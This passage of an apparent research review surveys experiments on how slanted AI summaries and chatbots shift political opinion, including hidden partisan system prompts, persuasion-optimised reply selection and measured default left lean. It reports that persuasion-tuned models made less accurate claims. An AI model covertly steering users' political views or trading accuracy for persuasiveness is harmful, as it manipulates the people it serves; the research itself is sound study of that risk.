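The control group saw only the search results. The other participants also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to summarize the results but emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The model worked from the headlines and snippets on the page, so the control group had access to the same information. The groups spent about the same time on the page, so extra reading is unlikely to explain the opinion change that followed.

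This experiment is a cleaner test of selection than the history experiment, although its topics are not straightforwardly liberal or conservative and "only the harms" is a blunter instruction than a political outlook. The table shows how far readers moved towards the summary's side, as standardised effects relative to the page without a summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
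|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| View of a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

The two kinds of summary shifted readers' attitudes by about the same amount in opposite directions. Readers of the benefits and readers of the harms differed by 0.77 points on a six-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation. That is somewhat more than the 0.4 between the liberal and conservative histories, as one would expect when the summary is openly one-sided and the question is about the subject it describes.

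Short summaries seem to have reliably changed how people felt about raw milk, but their effects on behavioural intentions and policy support are less certain. Xu and colleagues report that the summaries changed all three, and their planned tests support this, but those tests pool summaries of harms with summaries of benefits. When the two kinds are tested separately, only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on intentions or policy support. The difference between the two kinds could also be due to chance, with p-values of .27 for intentions and .097 for policy support.

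The researchers also varied the position of the summary. Moving an identically worded summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by about a quarter of a point (0.17 standard deviations). The gain was smaller and not significant for summaries of benefits, and position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views. The small gain for harms is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the effect of prominence alone.

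Xu and colleagues' data partly support Karell's guess about familiar subjects. For each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale, summaries of benefits shifted attitudes by 0.19 points less, about half their average effect. But familiarity made no difference to how far summaries of harms shifted attitudes. The researchers asked about familiarity after people had seen the page, so a persuasive summary could have influenced how well they thought they knew the topic.

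Two features of the design limit what the study can show about accurate framing. Participants could not click on any result, and the links led to invented websites, so a cautious person could not check the overview against a source they trusted. Some of the material was also false, and the researchers later corrected it for those who had seen it. On the topics with false material, misinformation accounts for part of the effect.

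### How much a partisan voice adds

A political instruction can change both what a text reports and how it sounds. Hackenburg and colleagues held the conclusion of each message fixed and varied the voice. Their 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read three messages of around 187 words each, on vaccine mandates, deportations and rigged elections. GPT-4 wrote some messages as a Democrat or a Republican and some with no persona, and political consultants wrote others. All participants then rated their support for each position on what was effectively a 100-point scale.

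A persona from the reader's own party was 1.23 points more persuasive than GPT-4 without a persona when the messages argued for a position, and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Personas from the reader's own party were also not clearly more persuasive than personas from the opposite party, except on two right-leaning claims. Their advantage was 4.26 points when arguing that American elections are rigged and 3.69 points when arguing against vaccine mandates.

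This result differs from that of the history experiment, where a political identity made a measurable difference. In that experiment, the identity shaped the whole account of the event, whereas in the persona experiment it could affect only the tone and the choice of arguments. This suggests that liberal and conservative prompts influence readers mostly through the text's content and that its partisan tone contributes little.

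That inference is somewhat uncertain, because the 95% interval around the 1.23-point advantage runs from about −0.9 to 3.4 points. The partisan voice could therefore have an effect as large as the liberal prompt's in the history experiment, which would be about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale when measured against the default answer. Readers also had trouble recognizing the personas' parties, so a more convincing impersonation might have been more persuasive.

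*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether softening the tone of partisan news changes how readers respond to it. In its first experiment, a language model replaced emotive words with milder synonyms but left the story's structure alone. This had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived the news. Reframing the headlines more thoroughly did make readers more receptive to news from the other side. These findings are consistent with the persona result, but they support it only indirectly because the outcomes were trust and openness, not opinions on an issue.

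The same researchers gave both versions to language models that answered the survey in place of people. The models reacted strongly to the milder wording, which had not changed the human readers' opinions. A developer who tests a chatbot's political influence on other chatbots could easily find an effect that does not occur in people.

The persona experiment also compared GPT-4 with consultants who write such messages for a living. Without a persona, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants by 3.01 points when arguing for the positions and by 2.35 when arguing against them. With a persona that matched the reader's party, its lead was 6.69 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 5.94 against vaccine mandates and 4.88 in favour of deportations, all of which are right-leaning positions. On the left-leaning side of each issue, the model and the consultants were about equally persuasive.

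The most likely reason is that all eight consultants were Democrats. Hackenburg and colleagues had difficulty recruiting conservatives, so people who probably opposed deportations wrote the human case for them. The researchers checked whether the consultants had put less effort into these messages and found them no shorter than the others, but they acknowledge that the consultants may still have been worse at arguing against their own convictions. The format also suited the consultants poorly, since they more often write slogans or speeches than 187-word paragraphs, and usually work in teams over several weeks. The left-leaning messages allow a fairer comparison because the consultants were arguing for their own side. On those messages, a plain request to GPT-4 produced text about as persuasive as theirs.

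## Opinion change after talking with a steered model

A chatbot can keep answering questions about the Seattle strike, while a written summary ends after a page. Someone who has just read about the strikers' food halls can ask who kept the electricity running, object that a general strike punishes people who have no part in the dispute, or ask whether the workers were right.

### What a conversation adds

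A framing prompt that the operator puts in the system prompt influences every one of those answers, and each reply can again include some facts and leave out others. The user's objections also show which doubts a reply needs to address, whereas the writer of a summary has to guess.

When a user asks whether the workers were right, a model with a liberal framing prompt can move from framing to advocacy. It could set out considerations on each side and give most of the space to wages, which is still framing, or it could advocate by answering yes and giving reasons. How often users ask for the model's opinion depends on the task. Fisher and colleagues found that about 6% of participants did so while learning about an unfamiliar policy, compared with 48% while dividing up a city budget.

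Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, measured how much a conversation adds to a single message. Their models tried to persuade British adults on political issues, either in a 200-word text or in a chat. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's text moved people by 6.1 points, and a chat with it moved them by a further 2.94. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. Talking was therefore about half as persuasive again as reading. (The paper puts the gain for GPT-4o at 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

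Some of that gain may come from more text, since the chats lasted nine minutes on average. Chats in an American experiment from November 2025 were closer to reading an article than to a discussion between equals, with the median participant typing 68 words and the chatbot 757 (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much volume matters by making a model write at the pace of a championship debater, with replies of about 51 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Unconstrained models had averaged 294 words per reply, with almost no delay. The limit hardly changed the number of turns, but it cut the persuasive effect by 4.2 points out of roughly 14 and erased the model's lead over debaters who had trained against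 it. Volume and speed together therefore explain perhaps a third of the effect, but the experiment cannot separate them because the limit changed both. The slower model still matched the debaters while writing only about 330 words per conversation.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

Fisher and colleagues gave each of 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Each person discussed two obscure topics with it, one that liberals tend to support and one that conservatives do. The conservative topics were covenant marriage and unilateralism, a foreign policy of acting without allies. Participants had to send at least three messages per topic, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after.

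Before the chat, participants could say they did not know enough to answer, but afterwards they had to choose a side. The measured change therefore includes people forming a first opinion as well as people revising one. Including both is appropriate because people often ask chatbots about things they know little about. The results were the same among participants who had known nothing about the topic.

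The table shows how much further each partisan model moved people than the neutral model did. The numbers are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression, a method for answers that come in ordered steps. Positive numbers mean movement in the conservative direction.

| Participants | Model | Topic conservatives support | Topic liberals support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Liberal | −0.85 | 0.01 (not significant) |
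| Democrats | Conservative | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| Republicans | Liberal | −0.79 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Conservative | 0.19 (not significant) | 1.42 |

Each coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so the 0.98 for Democrats means that the conservative model multiplied their odds of a more conservative change by about 2.7. With about 50 people of each party per model, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.3 to 5.4. The experiment is good evidence that a steered chatbot can shift the opinions of members of the other party, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the shift.

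Fisher and colleagues suspect that the ceiling effect on the liberal topics also occurred on the conservative ones, where Republicans already agreed with the conservative model. That would explain all three results near zero, though they did not test for it.

The neutral model's tendency to raise support for the liberal topics also makes the largest coefficients, 1.44 and 1.42, harder to interpret. They measure the difference between people whom the conservative model had moved away from a liberal policy and people whom the neutral model had moved toward it. The conservative model's effect would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had had no conversation. The table therefore does not show that conservative prompts work better than liberal ones.

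In the mayor's budget task, participants submitted a first budget, received the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final budget. Participants changed their budgets most when the model's political leaning was opposite to their own. The table gives the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
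|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

These are before-and-after changes, not differences from the neutral model. For example, the interval for the 3.0-point rise for public safety excludes zero, but the rise did not differ significantly from the change among Democrats who had talked to the neutral model (p = .13). Across both parties, both partisan models and all four areas, 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model were significant.

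The budget results are better evidence about advocacy than about framing, because the hidden instruction told each partisan model which areas should get more money and the task invited people to revise their plans after hearing from an adviser. Moving 5% of a hypothetical budget is also easier than changing one's mind about schools.

### The same models with and without an instruction to argue

Fisher and colleagues told their neutral model to be neutral, so their experiment cannot show what an instruction to argue adds to a model's ordinary behaviour. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in the 2026 version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Their 1,523 American participants each considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and gave 6,072 usable answers in total.

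For each proposal, a computer randomly assigned the participant to one of six conditions. Four involved chatting with models that had given especially conservative or liberal answers on that topic in earlier tests. For gun control, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of these four conditions, a system prompt told the model to argue its side of the proposal. In the other two, the same models had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The fifth condition was a chat with a model told to present both sides, and the sixth was no chat.

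The chats lasted three minutes, and participants then chose to support or oppose the proposal. They did not know which model they had or whether anyone had steered it. The main analysis is intention-to-treat, so it includes 391 cases in which the participant typed nothing during the three minutes.

The next table gives the odds ratio for choosing the conservative side in each condition, relative to the balanced-chat and no-chat conditions combined. A ratio below 1 means movement towards the liberal side.

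| Model | Told to argue its side | Talking naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning | 2.16 (1.74 to 2.67) | 0.97 (0.81 to 1.17) |
| Liberal-leaning | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.82) | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.19) |

Both instructions to argue changed users' opinions, and neither kind of model had a detectable effect without such an instruction. Agreement with users' existing views cannot explain this result, because the researchers had chosen the side in advance.

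Aldahoul and colleagues' main estimate for the instruction, an odds ratio of 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61), compares people whose models argued in opposite directions, so it is larger than the effect of a single instruction. The conservative instruction multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, and the liberal instruction multiplied them by 0.65, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Dividing this by the same ratio for the natural conversations (0.97/0.99, or 0.98) gives the published 3.36, apart from rounding. A company that adds one conservative instruction to its chatbot should therefore expect an odds ratio of about 2.16. One liberal instruction multiplied the odds of a liberal answer by 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The conservative instruction looks stronger, but the intervals overlap once both effects are expressed as movement towards the model's side.

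The researchers also express the 3.36 as an average marginal effect of 10.6 percentage points, meaning the change in the probability of an answer averaged over participants. They give no formula showing whether this covers the shift in one direction or the whole gap between the two. If a participant were equally likely to choose either side, an odds ratio of 2.16 would raise the probability of the conservative answer to 68%, and 0.65 would lower it to 39%, a gap of 29 points, or about 15 in each direction. People with firmer views would move less, but the typical participant would have to be about 90% certain of one answer beforehand for 10.6 points to be the whole gap.

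The paper also reports that about 60% of conversations with steered models ended on the model's side, compared with 50% of natural ones. If these percentages are based on participants' final answers, as they appear to be, a steered model won over about ten people in every hundred, and the groups steered in opposite directions ended up about 20 points apart. In that case, the 10.6 points are best understood as movement in one direction.

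A gap of 20 points around the middle corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.5, compared with about 0.4 for the gap between the liberal and conservative summaries in the history experiment by Shu and colleagues. Three minutes of argument had only a slightly larger effect than a page of accurate history. This may be because the chats were about gun control and immigration, where opinions are much more settled than they are about a strike in 1919. The comparison is also rough, because the two experiments measured opinion very differently.

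For the natural conversations, the overall odds ratio was 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17). Before collecting the data, Aldahoul and colleagues set the smallest effect worth finding at an odds ratio of 1.25 in each direction, which would raise support from 50% to about 56%. The interval rules out an effect that large but allows shifts of up to about two percentage points in each direction. They stopped recruiting at about 1,500 people under a rule in their plan, because more data had almost no chance of revealing an effect.

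A balanced chat also did not differ detectably from no chat (odds ratio 1.03, 90% interval 0.84 to 1.27). There is therefore no sign that talking about politics with a chatbot pushes people in one direction by itself, though a modest effect remains possible. A balanced chat could have moved some people left and others right, which would cancel out in the average.

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that models moved people by 3.5 points on average across all steered and unsteered conversations. This average depends on the study's design, which included more unsteered conversations than steered ones. With an even split, the same effects would have averaged around five points.

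Their experiment did not test a framing prompt, which would slant each answer without taking a side. The prompt asked for argument, though the researchers describe it as gentle, and the alternative was no political instruction. A framing prompt would presumably have an effect between zero and 10.6 points. Measuring that effect would require giving the same models a framing prompt and keeping the proposals and the three minutes the same.

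### What makes a prompted model more persuasive

In their *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied how they built and instructed the persuading model, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. They report effects in percentage points, but these are points on the 0-to-100 agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Aldahoul and colleagues' 10.6.

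| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, with open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
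| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. With this addition, Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Developers without the largest models can therefore also build chatbots this persuasive.

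The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and differed in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage. This matters to anyone who deploys or studies a slanted chatbot, because the effect of an unchanged political instruction could grow by a third or more over a year if the underlying model changes.

Giving the model personal information added surprisingly little to opinion change, given the public worry about messages tailored to each voter. The model may already do much of this tailoring in a live conversation, since people reveal their objections as they talk.

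Chen and colleagues compared newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points the conversations changed the share of people holding the view the chatbot argued for, compared with people who had no political conversation.

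| Model | Overall | Arguing the liberal side | Arguing the conservative side | Plain prompt | Prompt to use information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The models almost always argued as instructed, but some were more persuasive than others. None refused in the first experiment, and in the second Claude once discussed both sides instead of arguing for one. The ranking is fairly consistent across the two issues, with Claude first and Grok last, though the overall figures are uncertain enough that the order of neighbouring models could be reversed.

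In Chen and colleagues' experiment, every model was more persuasive when it argued the liberal side. However, they did not assign the side at random. Opponents of the policies heard the liberal case and supporters heard the conservative case, so the opponents may have held their views less firmly. Aldahoul and colleagues did assign the side at random, and the conservative instruction had the larger estimated effect. Neither result shows that one side's prompts are more persuasive in general.

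Prompting the model to use information was the most effective of eight strategies in the *Science* study, but Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage when they used the same prompt. It helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5. They also had a language model rate the conversations for ten strategies, and citing sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's opinions changed.

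Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with opinion change, while rebutting the participant was associated with less change. The opinion change could be the cause rather than the effect, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest action to someone who is already changing their mind and to rebut someone who is resisting.

The debating experiment's evidence on volume suggests one way to reconcile the findings. Recent models may supply plenty of material even when the prompt doesn't ask for facts, so asking adds little, while a limit on length removes material. But this would not explain why asking for facts made GPT-5 much less persuasive. For now, an operator would have to test the particular model to know whether asking for more facts would make a slanted chatbot more or less persuasive.

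Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes, and the true claims may account for most of the persuasion. Either way, a framing prompt by definition excludes false claims, so an accurate but slanted chatbot would probably have a smaller effect than the largest ones found for persuasion-optimised models.

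Fisher, Aldahoul and Chen and their colleagues measured opinions immediately after the chat. The *Science* study surveyed some participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is substantial for a conversation of under ten minutes, but the model was openly trying to persuade participants, and nobody has shown the same persistence for a framing prompt.

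The Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the researchers work, cautions that real-world effects may depend on whether users are willing to have long, effortful conversations about politics. Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

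## Whether the default answer is slanted and moves opinion by itself

Deciding whether a default answer leans to one side requires a definition of "neutral," and people use that word to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

Suppose a user asks whether the Seattle unions were right to strike.

| Meaning | What a model that is neutral in this sense does | How it could still favour a side |
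|---|---|---|
| Default | Gives whatever answer its training produces | The training may have given it a lean |
| Balanced | Sets out the case for the unions and the case against them at similar length | Somebody has to choose the sides and their best arguments |
| Centrist | Takes a position midway between liberals and conservatives | The midpoint depends on the country, the year and the issue |
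| Even-handed | Defends the strike for one user and attacks it for another, equally well | Users who ask for neither may still get a slanted account |

A model can be neutral in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a model that writes excellent essays for both sides on request may still praise the unions when nobody asks for an essay. Researchers can also measure uneven treatment of users separately. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models in multi-turn debates were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones.

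Whether a model looks slanted depends on where the centre is placed. Aldahoul and colleagues put American opinion on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican, and the median voter was at about 0.30. A model at 0.5, halfway between the partisans, would therefore be to the right of most voters, and a model that matched the median voter would look liberal if measured from 0.5.

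A balanced answer suits the question of whether the shipyard workers' strike was justified, but not whether they won their raise, which has a correct answer. The political economist Andrew Hall, whom Harrison (2025) interviewed for *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that a habit of neutrality could reinforce the status quo, which is also a kind of slant.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Rawls's argument that procedures, aims and effects cannot all be neutral at once, and that neutral effects are impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. Likewise, a summary of the strike could leave every reader's opinion of unions unchanged only if it taught them nothing relevant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts that neutrality is impossible and proposes eight ways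 to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a lean, and using a variety of models with different leans.

So none of the four meanings is a natural baseline, and each suits a different purpose. This matters in practice because the Trump administration wants AI to be free from ideological bias, but Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that its policy does not yet specify how to define or measure that.

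### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests judging a chatbot by how it changes people's minds rather than by whether its text is neutral. It would compare the chatbot's influence with the changes of opinion seen in deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that these polls are a fair way to change people's minds about it.

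The experiment used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as tax reform, climate, ranked-choice voting and rules for chatbots. Three quarters of the 4,088 participants discussed a set of proposals with one of six models, which had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after the policy chats as they had in the polls (p = .02 for general political issues and p = .01 for chatbot policy). There was no such pattern after the travel chats.

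Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with their users more than a human opponent would, though they did not test this.

The deliberative poll has gaps as a standard, which the researchers largely acknowledge. Experts still choose the briefing materials. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. If a chatbot gave people better information than the briefing did, the resulting difference would count against the chatbot. A positive association across many proposals is also a loose test, since it could appear even if the chatbot moderately pushed readers toward one party's positions. The method is useful for catching a model whose influence runs opposite to that of informed discussion, but it cannot show whether a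 given summary of the Seattle strike is slanted.

### Models among legislators, judges and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues compare models with people. They avoid the word "bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutrality that nobody has defined. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, to decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and to answer 46 survey questions as American voters. They then used statistical methods to place models and people on a common scale, with those that answered alike close together.

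The result depended heavily on the comparison group. Among legislators, most models fell between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, though they were liberal on a second dimension that roughly tracks civil rights. Among justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side. The most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, and GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the comparison with legislators and among the most liberal in the comparison with voters.

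The survey is probably a better guide to a model's lean than its positions on bills. The models sided with each party about half the time, but the text of a bill seldom makes clear which party supports it. A model that could not tell which party supported a bill would get a similar result, so the even split may partly reflect that inability rather than moderation.

The models were less moderate on individual issues than their averages suggest. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.

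These answers come from a model that was told to play a role and forced to reply in one word, which is not how most people use these models. Removing the instruction to pretend changed the answers only modestly, but several models refused to take a position when asked to answer as language models.

### Where the lean comes from

A base language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through instruction tuning, which trains it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to three models before and after this stage. The base versions mostly scored near the political centre. The tuned versions all moved left by 1.0 to 3.4 points and ended close to strong Democrats. On this scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

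The researchers conclude that tuning either introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. Amplification deserves more weight. Base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and tuning made their answers more consistent with one another. A base model that leans slightly but answers erratically will score near the centre, and tuning could bring out a lean it had already learned from the training text. The answers were not simply random, though, since they mostly stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Three openly available models are also too few to show what happens inside the companies whose chatbots most people use.

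### Answers to questions people really ask

To get closer to ordinary use, Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that Americans had put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and gave them to five newer models. Three other models labelled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, with its source hidden. The table shows the majority labels for answers to 883 questions. The net lean is the liberal percentage minus the conservative one.

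| Source of the answers | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

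The judges rated most answers from every model as neutral, including answers from models whose survey responses resemble those of strong Democrats. Models rarely take a side when a user asks a practical question about a law.

Grok's answers show a lot of slant in both directions, but it mostly cancels out, leaving a small net lean. Roughly a third of its conservative labels came from about 66 prompts for alternate histories involving the Nazis, so those labels are weak evidence of how it treats American conservatism.

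The study's weak point is its judges, which agreed with each other only modestly (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). According to the paper, they came from laboratories that had not made any of the answering models, but Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and an answering model, and OpenAI supplied a judge and the original answers. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently label neutral news articles as left-leaning. If these judges did the same, the figures in the liberal column are too high throughout, although that would not explain the differences between models.

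Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 assessments. Harrison reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven of the eight. Because Democrats saw it too, the result is unlikely to be just conservative suspicion. But an answer can seem slanted without being inaccurate, and most of the questions were about conflicts of values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

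Users in the study by Westwood and colleagues perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. But in the replayed conversations, OpenAI's older models and Grok leaned least. The two studies used different model versions, questions and judges, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for a company's other models or in other tests. When Westwood and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral, users saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance".

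A *Washington Post* test of newer models produced much more lopsided figures. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper limited answers to 30 words. That leaves little room for a second argument, although Gemini usually included one. The limit and the contentious questions probably explain much of the difference between DeepSeek's 70% and the 17% for its sister model in the replay.

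All these methods show that default answers lean left on average. But their estimates of how far vary so widely that a figure for default slant means little unless it is reported with the question, the answer's length and the judge.

### News summaries and the user's history

How slanted a default answer is depends on the task as much as on the model. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, a study of 13,777 articles and three browsers, about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received less slanted summaries, and 95% of neutral articles received neutral ones. When a model summarizes an article, the writer has already selected the facts that matter, but a model that writes about the Seattle strike from its training has to select them itself, which leaves more room for slant.

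The browsers treated the parties differently. They toned down 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them. But because the sample contained 4,203 hostile articles and only 835 favourable ones, each browser softened more hostile articles on average, about 950 compared with 340. The summaries therefore appear to hurt Republicans if judged by rates but to help them if judged by counts. The researchers' closer reading suggests that the difference in rates may only reflect how articles express the two stances.

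A chatbot's default answer may also vary between users. ChatGPT draws on a memory of earlier conversations. Most tests of default slant leave this memory out because they query the model through a programming interface. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton study, tested the effect of this memory on answers to 160 users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. The same election questions were put to each participant's account twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, which were not told the memory setting, rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

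The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. The researchers measured how much answers differed between the two settings and subtracted how much they differed within one setting. The remainder was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. These figures measure differences in the text, not changes in opinion, so they cannot be compared with a Cohen's d from a survey.

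An average this small can include large individual changes. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, received an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. The slant came mostly from emphasis, since sources and tone hardly differed.

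The results are preliminary. The audit probably understates personalization, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. Still, the results mean a test without user history measures only one version of the default answer.

### Why default summaries moved readers and natural chats did not

The results of two experiments on default slant seem to conflict. In the history experiment, people who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave more liberal answers than Wikipedia readers (d = 0.14). In the chat experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, natural conversations had no detectable effect.

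The two results conflict less when they are put in the same unit. The history result, a d of 0.14, would raise support for a liberal policy from 50% to about 55.6%, an odds ratio of 1.25. For the liberal-leaning models in the chat experiment, the interval extends to an odds ratio of 1.22 in the liberal direction, or a d of about 0.12. The history result is uncertain too, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.27. A true d of 0.1 would fit both experiments. By this rough conversion, even if the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large between the two estimates about one time in eight.

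The history result also looks fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence for no effect. Smaller groups make an effect harder to detect, but the liberal-framed summaries had a significant effect in all three.

The main test in the chat experiment could have missed a shift that all models shared, because it compared conservative-leaning models with liberal-leaning ones. If both kinds had pushed users slightly to the left by the same amount, the difference between them would still have been zero. Such a push is plausible because every model was on the Democratic side of the voter scale. The separate results for each kind of model could detect a shared shift. They don't show one either, but neither result rules out a shift of about five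 percentage points to the left.

If the difference is real, several features of the experiments could explain it.

Every group in the history experiment read something, so comparing the default summaries with the Wikipedia articles cannot show that a default answer changes the opinion someone already had. The summaries may have moved readers left, the articles may have moved them right, or both. The chat experiment did include people who had no conversation, and its result was the same whether the researchers compared natural chats with no chat or with a balanced one.

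The most likely explanation is **the amount of slant**. Aldahoul and colleagues selected models by their one-word survey answers, but models that look partisan on a survey mostly gave neutral answers to real questions. Three of the four chat topics were gun control, immigration and taxes, where the models' lean is comparatively weak. A sample chat screen also invited users to ask for pros and cons, which calls for a balanced answer. By contrast, GPT-4o's default summaries tended to have a liberal framing even when Shu and colleagues dropped the instruction to write as a historian and teacher. Nobody has scored the chats and the summaries on the same scale of slant, so this explanation remains an inference.

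Steered models changed opinions in three-minute chats, so the short format does not prevent persuasion. The unsteered model's effect also stayed close to zero (an odds ratio of 1.02) when people who typed nothing were excluded. But an argument can fit into one sentence, whereas framing builds up through many small choices, and a short chat contains fewer of those than a full text.

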